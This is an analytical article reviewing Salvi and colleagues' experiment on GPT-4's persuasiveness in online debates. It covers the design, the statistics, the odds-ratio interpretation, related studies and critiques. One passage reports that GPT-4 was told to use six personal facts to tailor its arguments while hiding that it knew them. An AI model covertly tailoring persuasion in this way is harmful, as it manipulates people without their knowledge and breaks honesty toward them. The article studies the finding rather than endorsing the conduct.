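# Francesco Salvi's finding that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive than humans

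## What did the experiment test, and how was it run?

In a randomized experiment, 900 people in the United States debated in writing against either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 moved people's opinions more than human opponents did when it had six basic facts about the person it was debating. Without those facts, it showed no reliable advantage over human debaters. Humans who were given the facts showed no reliable advantage over humans who weren't.

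Francesco Salvi led the work as a master's student in co-author Robert West's lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. Salvi is now a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton, where another co-author, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, advises him. The remaining author, Riccardo Gallotti, works at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy.

The paper exists in two versions. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a preprint that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues posted in March 2024, reported on 820 participants. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 and reported on 900. The main result hardly changed. The preprint reported 81.7% higher odds of greater agreement with the opponent, and the journal version reported 81.2%.

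Personalization here means giving a persuader six facts about the person to be persuaded, so that the persuader can tailor the arguments: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Microtargeting is personalization at scale, as in political advertising. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and promoted itself as able to infer voters' personalities from their online behavior and exploit their weaknesses. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, think the firm's claims were most likely exaggerated. Microtargeting was also hard to carry out, because software could already profile people but humans still had to write a separate message for each profile. Language models removed the need for that labor.

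### Why the question was open in early 2024

By then there was decent evidence that language models could write persuasive text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) reported three experiments with 4,829 Americans. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for policies such as a public smoking ban by roughly 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Messages by ordinary people, where tested, did about equally well. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real covert propaganda from Iran and Russia. The propagandist's thesis was accepted by 24.4% of people who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4% of those who had read the original article, and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's imitation.

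Results on personalization conflicted. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile, such as an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts. Their seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total. Simchon and colleagues had language models rewrite political advertisements for people high or low in openness to experience, a standard personality trait. Readers found the matching versions slightly more persuasive when ChatGPT rewrote them, but with the older GPT-3 the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

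The largest of these studies, Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), found no evidence that tailoring made messages more persuasive. Its 8,587 participants saw either no message or a single GPT-4 message of about 200 words. Tailored messages raised support for a policy position by an average of 4.83 percentage points and generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). Messages based on nine personal attributes did no better than messages based on one.

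The studies probably conflict partly because they measured different things. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement, and Matz and colleagues, in their early studies, asked which of two advertisements worked better on them. Hackenburg and Margetts asked people for their views on the policy itself, which is a harder test because a reader can admire a message without being persuaded by it. They also tailored messages to demographic and political facts instead of personality, using ten attributes that cover nearly the same ground as Salvi's six. That makes their study, which found no significant benefit from tailoring, the closest precedent for Salvi's experiment.

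All of these studies used static text, however, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that personalization might help more in a dialogue of several turns. Salvi's experiment tested that setting. Salvi and colleagues claim as new their direct comparison of humans and a large language model in the same kind of live conversation, with personal data available to either. FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025) goes a little further than that, presenting the experiment as the first study of persuasion in real conversations. The preprint itself cites two earlier systems, a 2021 debating machine that fell short against expert human debaters and a 2020 chatbot that asked people to give to charity. In EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, West worried that people online may be talking to a chatbot without knowing it.

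### A debate from start to finish

Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person could take part in only one debate and received £2.50. The median session lasted 16 minutes.

1. The participant fills in a short survey on the six facts. An opponent in a personalized debate later sees these answers, so the "personal data" are what people chose to report about themselves.
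2. Every five minutes, the platform takes everyone who has finished the survey and randomly draws a condition, a matching opponent, a proposition to debate and the side that each debater will argue.
3. Before learning which side that is, the participant has one minute to rate agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, and to say how much thought they had given it in the past.
4. The participant now learns the side and has four minutes to write an opening argument.
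5. A rebuttal of the opponent's opening follows, with a limit of three minutes.
6. The conclusion, also three minutes, can answer the opponent's rebuttal or repeat earlier points.
7. The participant rates the proposition again and guesses whether the opponent was a human or an AI.
8. The platform reveals what the opponent really was.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because someone who already knew that they had to defend school uniforms might shift their first rating in favour of uniforms. Comparing it with the second rating would then mean little.

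The experiment measured persuasion as movement towards the opponent's side, whatever the participant believed at the start. Suppose a participant had to argue for keeping the penny in circulation. If their agreement with that proposition fell from 4 before the debate to 3 after it, they had moved towards their opponent's side. If it rose from 3 to 4, they had moved further towards the side they were assigned. The platform assigned sides at random, so some people had to argue against their own convictions, which may have made them weaker opponents.

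The researchers told participants not to use AI tools, because arguments written by ChatGPT would have undermined the comparison between humans and GPT-4. They then read the debates and removed those with clear signs of AI use or plagiarism. They had also publicly registered the design in advance, which limited their ability to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

### The four conditions

The experiment varied whether a participant's opponent was a human or GPT-4, and whether that opponent had six facts about the participant. The baseline for comparison was debates between two people who were given no such facts. "Generic GPT-4" refers to the model without the facts, and "personalized GPT-4" to the model with them.

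In the personalized human debates only one of the two people saw the other's survey answers. Salvi and colleagues then analyzed only the opinions of the person whose answers were on view, because that person is in the same position as someone facing personalized GPT-4. In the baseline debates both people's opinions count. The preprint's numbers therefore work out like this:

| Condition | Debates | Participants | Participants whose opinions enter the analysis |
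|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human with the six facts | 110 | 220 | 110 |
| Generic GPT-4 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Personalized GPT-4 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 560 | 820 | 710 |

According to a footnote in the preprint, that condition had only 110 debates because the team was still collecting another 40. Those 40 debates between humans required 80 more people, which brings the total to the 900 participants in the journal version and every condition to 150 debates. The late participants could presumably enter only that condition, so their assignment was not fully random. This small flaw does not affect the comparison between GPT-4 and the human baseline.

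### What GPT-4 had to work with

The model was gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023, with no special training for persuasion. Its short instructions, which the preprint includes in full, told it to pretend to be in an online debate, named the topic and its side, and called for an opening argument of one or two sentences. They also told it to skip greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen" and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The model received the human's opening argument before writing its rebuttal, and the human's rebuttal before writing its conclusion. The model's rebuttal and conclusion had the same length limit as its opening.

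People had a time limit but no length limit, and they wrote more than GPT-4 did. Any advantage the model had therefore did not come from writing longer arguments.

Personalized GPT-4 received one extra paragraph of instructions, which listed the six facts about the opponent, with "important!" beside political orientation. The model was told to use these facts astutely to craft arguments more likely to convince that opponent. It was also told not to mention the facts or reveal that it knew them, so a participant would have seen no open sign of tailoring.

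GPT-4 tailored its case mostly by choosing different arguments for different people. Salvi gave Dolan (2025) an example in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*. In debates on a universal basic income, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. A human campaigner could easily think of that, but the model did it on request, within two sentences, for whichever of the 30 topics came up.

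### How 60 topics became 30

The researchers wanted propositions that anyone could argue from either side without preparation. They drew 60 candidates from debate websites and practice lists for competitive debaters, and left out questions that were too technical (whether the Senate should keep the filibuster) or that required data (whether human activity is the main cause of climate change).

In November 2023, Salvi and colleagues had 20 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each candidate topic, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. The researchers first dropped the ten most one-sided topics, those with the largest gap between the numbers of raters who agreed and disagreed, and then the 20 that raters found hardest to debate.

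That left 30, which they sorted by strength of opinion. The strength *S* of a topic is the average distance of its ratings from the neutral answer, 3:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ |3 − *A*ᵢ|

where *A*ᵢ is the agreement rating from worker *i* and *N* is 20. If everyone answers "neutral", *S* is 0; if half of the workers strongly agree and half strongly disagree, *S* is 2, the maximum. The ten topics with the lowest scores became the low-strength group, the next ten the medium group and the last ten the high group. Whether to keep the penny is a low-strength topic, the use of animals in scientific research a medium one, and the use of race in college admissions a high one. Each topic got five debates in every condition once the collection was complete. The journal version counts the three groups as a third factor in the design, so it speaks of 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3), which works out at 50 debates in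 each.

The grouping of topics by opinion strength is the weakest part of the design. It put abortion and the death penalty in the low-strength group and school uniforms in the high-strength group, which is not how most people would sort American controversies. Only twenty people rated each topic, so a few unusual answers could move it into a different group. The preprint reports that the groups correlated very poorly with the strength of opinion participants showed just before their debates, and that this individual measure was far better at predicting whether someone would change their rating at all. A difference in results between the low and high groups is therefore poor evidence about how GPT-4 affects firmly held opinions.

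## How much more persuasive was GPT-4, and what do the odds mean?

In the preprint's data, debating personalized GPT-4 instead of a person raised a typical participant's chance of finishing on the opponent's side of neutral from about 25% to about 38%. Salvi and colleagues expressed this difference as an 81.7% increase in odds. The journal version added a second figure, 64.4%, which several news outlets misunderstood.

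### Scoring a change of mind

Salvi and colleagues flipped the ratings of everyone who had argued for the proposition, so that a higher score always means closer agreement with the opponent's side. If *A* is a person's agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, the aligned agreement score is 6 − *A* for someone who argued for it and *A* for someone who argued against it.

For the penny's defender whose agreement fell from 4 to 3, the aligned score rises from 2 to 3. If the same person had argued against the penny, the same fall would lower the aligned score from 4 to 3, one point away from the opponent. Reversing the scale assumes that someone who gives "keep the penny" a 4 would give "scrap the penny" a 2, which seems harmless.

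### The regression model

Salvi and colleagues analyzed the ratings with an ordinal model, which relies only on the order of the answers. It treats each rating as a rough measure of an underlying opinion that varies continuously. The numbers 1 to 5 are only labels for ordered answers, so moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may be a smaller change of mind than moving from neutral to "agree". Comparing average scores or using an ordinary linear regression would treat both changes as one unit.

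In practice the model replaces one question about the final score with four yes/no questions. Is the score above 1? Above 2? Above 3? Above 4? These are the four cut-points. For each cut-point *a*, and with slightly simpler symbols than the preprint's, the equation is:

log [ P(*post* ≤ *a*) / P(*post* > *a*) ] = *α*ₐ + *β*ₐ · *pre* − *τ* · *T*

*Pre* and *post* are the aligned scores before and after the debate. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that *post* is at or below the cut-point.

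- *α*ₐ is the intercept, which sets how common low scores are in the human baseline. Each cut-point has its own.
- *β*ₐ · *pre* accounts for where the participant started. It stands for four coefficients at each cut-point, one for every step between neighboring starting scores, so the effect of the starting opinion can differ from one cut-point to the next.
- *τ* · *T* is the treatment effect. *T* marks the condition, and each of the three conditions other than the baseline has its own *τ*. Because of the minus sign, a positive *τ* makes higher scores more likely. Raising *e* to the power *τ* gives the odds ratio.

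The treatment effect has no subscript *a* because Salvi and colleagues assume that it is the same at all four cut-points. If personalized GPT-4 multiplies the odds of scoring above 2 by some factor, it multiplies the odds of scoring above 4 by the same factor. This assumption is called proportional odds. Their model is a *partial* proportional odds model because it allows the effect of the starting opinion to differ between cut-points.

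They tested the assumption first. The starting opinion clearly violated it, so they exempted that variable. The three treatments passed, personalized GPT-4 comfortably (p = 0.32) and humans with personal data narrowly (p = 0.06). Passing such a test doesn't prove that the assumption holds, but a moderate violation would probably not matter much. Harrell (2020) argues in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal* that the model usually estimates a treatment effect reasonably well even when the assumption fails.

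Each baseline debate contributes two opinions, which are not independent because a lively or hostile exchange affects both people. Salvi and colleagues therefore also clustered the errors by debate, which allows for correlation between the two opinions. Otherwise the baseline might have looked more precise than it was.

### Three effects against the human baseline

The preprint's results were:

| Condition | Change in odds of a higher aligned score | 95% confidence interval | p |
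|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized GPT-4 | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% | below 0.01 |
| Generic GPT-4 | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% | 0.31 |
| Human with the six facts | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% | 0.38 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. It is also very wide, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest advantage for personalized GPT-4 to odds more than two and a half times the baseline. The evidence that personalized GPT-4 beat the human debaters is decent, but the experiment did not measure the size of its lead precisely.

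The other two rows are inconclusive. Generic GPT-4 beat humans only in the point estimate, although the preprint describes it as still outperforming them. It could have been somewhat worse than the human debaters or nearly as good as personalized GPT-4 appeared to be. Humans with the six facts did slightly worse than humans without them, by an amount that chance could easily produce. Because all three effects are comparisons with human debaters, finding out whether the facts themselves helped GPT-4 requires a direct comparison of the model with and without them.

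*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the journal version, reports a main effect of +81.2%, with an interval from +26.0% to +160.7%. This is hardly independent confirmation, since both versions presumably compare the same 150 people who debated personalized GPT-4 with the same 300 people in the baseline. The 40 late debates added nobody to either group. They could shift the comparison only slightly, by changing the statistical model's estimate of how much the starting opinion matters.

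Random assignment can still produce groups that differ by chance, for instance if more easily persuaded people happened to face GPT-4. To check for this, Salvi and colleagues added all six personal attributes to their statistical model. The coefficient for personalized GPT-4 fell from 0.60 to 0.57, which corresponds to about 77% higher odds, and remained significant (p < 0.01).

In that analysis, Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of ending closer to their opponent (p = 0.02). This was the only significant result among 25 demographic coefficients, and 25 tests at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive by chance. It also covers both human and AI opponents, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 was especially good at persuading Republicans. The preprint's discussion section goes further than its analyses when it claims that language models significantly outperformed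 humans "across every topic and demographic". The model with demographics estimates one average effect for each condition, not a separate GPT-4 effect for groups such as women or people over 65.

### From odds to chances

Odds of 1 to 3 mean one success for every three failures, a chance of 25%. Raising those odds by 81.7% means multiplying them by 1.817, which gives about 1.8 to 3, or a chance of about 38%. The preprint's appendix has the estimates needed to repeat this calculation with the actual results. The intercept for the third cut-point is 1.10, so in the human baseline the chance of finishing above the midpoint is 1 / (1 + *e*^1.10), or 25%. Subtracting the treatment effect of 0.60 leaves 0.50, so the chance under the treatment is 1 / (1 + *e*^0.50), or 38%.

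The same calculation works at the other cut-points. Salvi and colleagues did not publish the percentages below, which follow from their coefficients:

| Final aligned score | Human baseline | Personalized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 85% | 91% |
| 3 or higher | 61% | 74% |
| 4 or 5 | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% |

The odds rise by the same factor in every row, but the chances rise by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the row. This is because an odds ratio changes chances most near 50% and less near 0% or 100%. With a baseline of 25%, the confidence interval implies that personalized GPT-4 would bring the share above the midpoint to between 30% and 47%.

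These percentages describe a kind of average participant. The intercepts weight the five possible starting scores equally, but real participants were not spread evenly over the scale, so the shares that Salvi and colleagues observed would differ somewhat.

### Where the 64.4% comes from

According to the journal abstract, personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time "in debate pairs where AI and humans were not equally persuasive". This figure is almost certainly the odds ratio converted to a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644) rather than a count of debates, so it adds no evidence beyond the 81.2% increase in odds.

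No participant debated both GPT-4 and a human, so the comparison has to be between different people. Someone who debated personalized GPT-4 is paired with a similar person who debated a human, and the question is which of them ended up closer to their opponent's side. If both ended up equally close, the pair is a tie and is left out.

When the outcome is yes or no, dividing the odds ratio by itself plus one gives the exact share of untied pairs in which GPT-4 comes out ahead. Suppose the outcome is whether someone finished above the midpoint. In 28% of pairs, only the person who faced GPT-4 did (0.38 × 0.75). In 16%, only the other person did (0.25 × 0.62). The remaining 56% are ties. Leaving those out, GPT-4 comes out ahead in 28 of 44, or 64%.

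The shortcut is no longer exact when there are more than two possible answers. Agresti (1980), in *Generalized Odds Ratios for Ordinal Data*, proposed pairing members of one group with members of another, then dividing the number of pairs in which the second group's member scores higher by the number in which that member scores lower. He showed that this ratio equals the ordinary odds ratio when there are two groups and two possible answers. The two generally differ on a longer scale. If we apply his measure to the preprint's coefficients on the actual five-point scale, the person who faced personalized GPT-4 ends up closer to the opponent's position in 47% of pairs, the person who faced a human does in 29%, and 24% are ties. Excluding ties, the person who faced GPT-4 ends up closer in 62% of pairs.

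On a scale so fine that ties never happen, the share would be lower still. Harrell (2022), in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*, gives the exact formula for that case, where *r* is the odds ratio:

P(higher) = *r*(*r* − ln *r* − 1) / (*r* − 1)²

With *r* = 1.812 this comes to 60%. *Ordinal Probability Effect Measures for Group Comparisons in Multinomial Cumulative Link Models* (Agresti and Kateri, 2017) gives a simpler approximation, which also comes to 60%. So 64.4% is a little high for a five-point rating, though the difference is too small to change how the experiment should be viewed. For comparison, two equally persuasive debaters would each get 50%.

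Agresti and Kateri recommend probabilities of this kind because researchers often find odds ratios hard to interpret. The coverage of Salvi's experiment supports them. Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* reported that GPT-4 with personal information was "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents", and Open Forum's *ChatGPT me up* used the same wording. The 64.4% is how often GPT-4 came out ahead, not how much more persuasive it was.

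Other accounts left out the ties. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reported that language models were more persuasive than humans "64% of the time". The headline of eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* has the same error, although the article limited the figure to debates with clear results. Salvi also told Dolan that GPT-4 was more persuasive "about 64% of the time" and called this a landslide. With ties included, GPT-4 still has a clear lead, 47% to 29%, but it is not ahead in most comparisons.

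A University of Groningen page similarly misstates the preprint's figure, describing participants as "81.7% more likely" to increase their agreement with the AI. An 81.7% increase in a 25% chance would bring it to 45%, while the same increase in the odds brings it to only 38%. EPFL's account kept the word "odds". The preprint's abstract is slightly imprecise too, since it refers to the odds of "increased agreement". The model estimates how high the final score is for people with a given starting score, which is not quite the same as the chance that the score went up.

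### How far opinions moved

The raw averages are cruder than the model because they treat every step on the scale as equal, but they show which way opinions moved in each condition, which the odds ratio does not. In the human baseline, the aligned score fell by 0.22 points, so people who debated another person ended up, on average, further from their opponent and closer to the side they had been told to argue. With personalized GPT-4, the score rose by an average of 0.14 points, the only average increase in any condition.

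The gap between the two is 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or around 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes in opinion. About three fifths of the gap comes from people hardening their views after debating humans, and two fifths from people moving towards GPT-4's position.

The movement towards personalized GPT-4 is also uncertain on its own. The preprint gives a standard deviation of 1.18 for the 150 people in that condition, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to +0.33 points. The data therefore show fairly well that people who faced personalized GPT-4 ended up closer to their opponent than people who faced a human did, but they are much weaker evidence that personalized GPT-4 drew people towards its side from where they started.

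A separate analysis tested whether people changed their rating in either direction. The odds of a change were about 52% higher with personalized GPT-4 than in the human baseline (p = 0.04), and nearly the same as the baseline in the other two conditions. People were also much less likely to change their rating on topics that the Mechanical Turk workers had said they knew a lot about.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that the debate format is partly responsible for pushing people away from their opponent's position. Participants wrote their own case before they saw their opponent's, and people can persuade themselves of a position by arguing for it. The preprint also cites earlier research which found that people's opinions hardened when they expressed them or met with disagreement.

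If that explanation is right, writing arguments pushed participants towards their own side, opponents pulled them back, and the −0.22 is the net effect. Human opponents may have been quite persuasive, but not enough to cancel the effect of the writing. The experiment can't separate the two effects because every group debated. The most useful addition would have been a group that wrote arguments for an assigned side but never read a reply. If that group had moved 0.4 points towards its own side, for example, it would imply that human opponents pulled participants back about 0.2 points and GPT-4 with personal data pulled them back more than 0.5.

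## Did the personal data make the difference, and were the humans a fair comparison?

The six facts probably helped GPT-4, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that personalized GPT-4 beat the human debaters. Personalized GPT-4 did significantly better than the human baseline and generic GPT-4 did not, but that contrast alone doesn't establish that the facts made the difference. Dolan nevertheless wrote that the results suggest GPT-4 was "uniquely good at using personal traits".

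A significant result for personalized GPT-4 and a non-significant one for generic GPT-4 don't show that the personal data made the difference. Suppose generic GPT-4 had raised the odds by 40% (p = 0.08) and personalized GPT-4 had raised them by 47% (p = 0.04). Only the second result would count as significant, even though the two versions had performed almost identically. Only a direct comparison of the two GPT-4 groups can show whether the personal data helped.

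### Comparing the two GPT-4 groups

Salvi and colleagues reran their statistical model with generic GPT-4 as the baseline and found that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive (p = 0.04). Dividing the two odds ratios against humans (1.817 / 1.213) gives about 1.50, so the odds of a higher aligned score were about 50% higher when GPT-4 had the personal data. For a typical participant, that raises the chance of finishing on the opponent's side of neutral from about 29% to about 38%.

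A 50% increase in the odds with a p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 120%, so the personal data may have had almost no effect or may have more than doubled the odds. The result would also fail a standard correction for even two tests, and four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons.

The result is also sensitive to the choice of regression model. When Salvi and colleagues added participants' personal attributes to the regression, the coefficients for personalized and generic GPT-4 were 0.57 and 0.21, compared with 0.60 and 0.19 in the main analysis. The odds of greater agreement were then about 43% higher with personal data than without, and a rough calculation gives a p-value near 0.07. The estimate barely changed, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it shows how close the result is to the usual threshold for significance.

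Another problem is that the extra paragraph in personalized GPT-4's instructions told it to be persuasive, while generic GPT-4's instructions never did. Some of the gap could therefore come from that request, and a larger sample would not fix this.

A simple control would be to give generic GPT-4 the same request without any facts. Another would be to give it facts about someone else. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of donation appeals by people and language models, included a control like the second. Appeals tailored to the wrong recipient did worse than generic ones, so in that setting it mattered whether the tailoring fitted the reader.

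According to Dolan, the journal version found that personalized GPT-4 was especially effective on low-strength topics, while its effect on high-strength topics was weaker and not significant. Here too, the fact that one result is significant and the other isn't doesn't by itself show that the effects differ. Each result is also based on only about 50 debates with personalized GPT-4, and the topic groups themselves are weak.

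### Did GPT-4 use the facts better than people did?

The preprint concludes that GPT-4 exploited personal information "far more effectively than humans". It is fairly clear that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than people who had the same six facts. Dividing 1.817 by 0.826 gives odds about 2.2 times as high, with a rough 95% interval from 1.4 to 3.4. But this ratio includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people when neither had the facts.

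Whether GPT-4 made better *use* of the facts depends on how much they improved its performance, compared with how much they improved people's performance. The preprint reports no test of this, but its coefficients allow a rough one:

(0.60 − 0.19) − (−0.19 − 0) = 0.60

The first bracket is GPT-4's improvement, and the second is the change for people, whose baseline is 0 by definition. The difference between them has a standard error of about 0.3, estimated from the published intervals and the p-value of 0.04. That puts it about two standard errors from zero, right at the 5% significance threshold. The difference equals the coefficient for personalized GPT-4 only by coincidence.

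About a third of that 0.60 comes from humans doing slightly worse with personal data than without it, which may well be chance. If the data made no difference to how humans did, GPT-4's advantage in using it would shrink to its own improvement of 0.41. So GPT-4 plausibly used personal data better than humans did, but "far more effectively" is too strong for this evidence.

The data leave room for a moderate benefit to people, so it is also too strong to say that the facts were useless to them. If people did gain nothing, one possible reason is that most don't know how to tailor arguments on the fly, as Salvi told Dolan. West's explanation, according to EPFL, is that a language model is almost every human on the internet put together, because it has learned from millions of online arguments and from books and papers on the psychology of persuasion.

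Another reason Salvi and colleagues mention is that people given personal data got no extra time to use it. They had four minutes to read a stranger's profile, work out what might appeal to that person and type an opening argument. They also may not have tried very hard, since participants received a fixed payment and the preprint describes no bonus for changing an opponent's mind. Giving people ten minutes with the profile and a reward for persuasion would show whether they lack the skill or just lacked time and motivation.

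### What changed in GPT-4's arguments?

If the personal data helped GPT-4, its arguments must have changed. Salvi and colleagues looked for the change with LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotional language, and scores texts for qualities such as analytical thinking and authenticity. They also used a standard measure of readability.

The program found clear differences between GPT-4's writing and people's. GPT-4 wrote more analytically, while people wrote texts that were longer, easier to read, and used "I" and "you" more. Some of these differences reflect GPT-4's instructions. A separate classifier, which scored the opening arguments for their social content, found more factual knowledge in GPT-4's writing and more support, trust, playfulness and appeals to similarity in people's.

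Personalized and generic GPT-4 scored nearly the same on the LIWC measures of writing style, as did people with and without the personal data. Both versions of GPT-4 wrote more analytically than people, so that style can't explain why the personalized version did better than the generic one.

Salvi told Dolan that the advantage came from GPT-4's choice of arguments, not its style. This is quite plausible, because LIWC can hardly detect such choices. In the debates on basic income, a sentence about growth for a Republican and a sentence about inequality for a Democrat could have the same pronouns, tone and reading difficulty.

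This example shows that GPT-4 could change its case to suit its opponent, but not how often it did so or whether that persuaded anyone. Even two debates on the same topic without personal data would differ somewhat. To better test how often GPT-4 adapts its case, researchers could have it write hundreds of openings on each topic for different profiles, then have readers who can't see the profiles sort the arguments by content. The original transcripts are too few for this, with only five debates per topic involving personalized GPT-4, but the test would need no new debates.

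Testing whether the choice of arguments matters would require another experiment. Researchers could randomly give Republicans either the argument GPT-4 chose for a Republican or the one it chose for a Democrat, and do the same with Democrats. If arguments chosen for people's own party changed their opinions more, that would be good evidence for Salvi's explanation.

West suggested to EPFL that researchers could also ask the model why it makes a particular argument to a particular person. That might produce useful hypotheses, but researchers would still need an experiment to test them, because the model's explanation could be plausible yet have little to do with how it produced the argument.

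### How fair was the human baseline?

There are several reasons to think the human debaters were weaker than they could have been. This matters for whether GPT-4 is more persuasive than people, but it could not explain the gap between personalized and generic GPT-4, because neither condition had a human persuader. Generic GPT-4 was also compared with the same human debaters and did not reliably beat them, so any weakness on their part was not enough for the model to win clearly without personal data.

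The most obvious limitation is that the human debaters were ordinary people recruited through Prolific, with no training in persuasion. They were a reasonable stand-in for strangers arguing online but a poor one for campaigners or professional debaters, and the experiment didn't test GPT-4 against experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found that newer models beat elite debaters, but that coached debaters tied an AI held to human speed and message length.

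Many participants also had to defend a position they didn't hold, and may have done so half-heartedly. Salvi and colleagues tested this objection in the debates between two people without personal data, by checking whether people were more persuasive when they already agreed with the side they had to argue. The effect was not significant (p = 0.18), and those who agreed more with their side were, if anything, slightly less persuasive.

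This is a decent reply. A non-significant result in 150 debates would normally be weak evidence against a real effect, but it is stronger here because the estimate points the other way. However, the check relies on a single 1-to-5 rating of agreement, which doesn't measure how much someone cares about a topic. It also can't show how well people would argue on topics they chose themselves.

Salvi and colleagues concede more on the time limits, which they say may have made participants less creative and less persuasive, but they offer no test of this. A person who needs three minutes to think of a good reply has no time left to write it, while a language model can produce one in seconds. GPT-4 was also restricted, since its arguments could be only one or two sentences long. The experiment can't show which side would have gained more from looser rules.

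The format was also artificial. Salvi compared it to "a mini academic debate" when he spoke to Dolan. He thought some exchanges on Twitter and Reddit follow similar principles, but said it was an open question whether the AI would do as well in real online discussions. People in those discussions can ignore an argument, change the subject or leave, while participants in the experiment were paid to stay and respond.

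Outside researchers differed on how far the finding generalizes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School thought the mechanisms would apply in countries such as Spain, and suggested that it may be time to consider controls on algorithmic persuasion. David Losada, a computer scientist, was more cautious, citing the restricted format and biased sample. He called for tests in other languages and with people from more diverse places.

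Losada's caution seems better supported here. Every participant lived in the United States, and the personal detail marked as important in GPT-4's instructions was political orientation, recorded in American party terms. The experiment provides no direct evidence about countries where a party label reveals less about a person's views.

Losada also doubted whether a persuader would normally have access to facts such as ethnicity or political affiliation. Salvi and colleagues expect this to be less of an obstacle, citing research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from people's social media posts. They think more detailed data could make the effect stronger. But inferred facts will sometimes be wrong, and if mismatched appeals backfire as they did in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, the errors would reduce the benefit. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia told Science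 Media Centre Spain that chatbots usually gather information about their users as they talk. That is the most relevant case, but Salvi's experiment didn't test it and used only one model.

### Is it easier to concede to a machine?

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed their opponent was an AI. People who debated another person did no better than chance, so around half also thought they had faced an AI. Participants were somewhat more likely to guess "human" when a text was easy to read or used the first person, though both results were borderline.

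FBK reports that people agreed more with their opponent when they believed it was an AI. According to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, the researchers speculate that losing an argument to a machine hurts people's egos less. If so, being recognized as a machine might have given GPT-4 an advantage unrelated to its arguments.

Participants guessed what their opponent was after the debate, so someone might have been persuaded by an unusually clear and logical case and then concluded that a machine had written it. FBK acknowledges that the cause could run in either direction, and adds that beliefs about the opponent can't fully account for the results.

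A rough calculation suggests that believing the opponent was an AI is unlikely to explain all of personalized GPT-4's effect. Participants believed they had faced an AI in about 75% of the GPT-4 debates and 50% of the human ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. Personalized GPT-4 raised a typical participant's chance of finishing on its side of neutral by about 13 points. To account for that whole increase, the belief would have to raise a person's chance by about 50 points, which seems implausible. It should also have helped generic GPT-4 about as much, since people recognized that version too.

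Experiments that randomly vary what people are told about a chatbot avoid the problem of cause and effect, and so far they don't show that people concede more readily to a machine. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot labeled as either an AI or a human. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, partly because people should worry less about losing face in front of a machine, but participants found the AI-labeled chatbot more threatening to their self-image. However, the study excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which might have made the human label look more effective than it was.

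Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no evidence that the chatbot was less persuasive when it was described as an expert, which implied that it was human. They attribute its persuasiveness to its facts and evidence rather than to how it was described.

Some evidence points the other way. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, in which people read arguments against their own views. The text was the same for everyone, but people were more receptive when they thought an AI had written it, because they saw an AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. However, people can be receptive without changing their minds, and these participants read a message instead of defending a position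 against an opponent. A debate may put more pride at stake than reading a message or talking privately about a conspiracy theory, so the ego explanation could still account for a small part of GPT-4's lead. Testing it would require repeating Salvi's debates with opponents randomly labelled as human or AI.

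## Have later experiments found the same?

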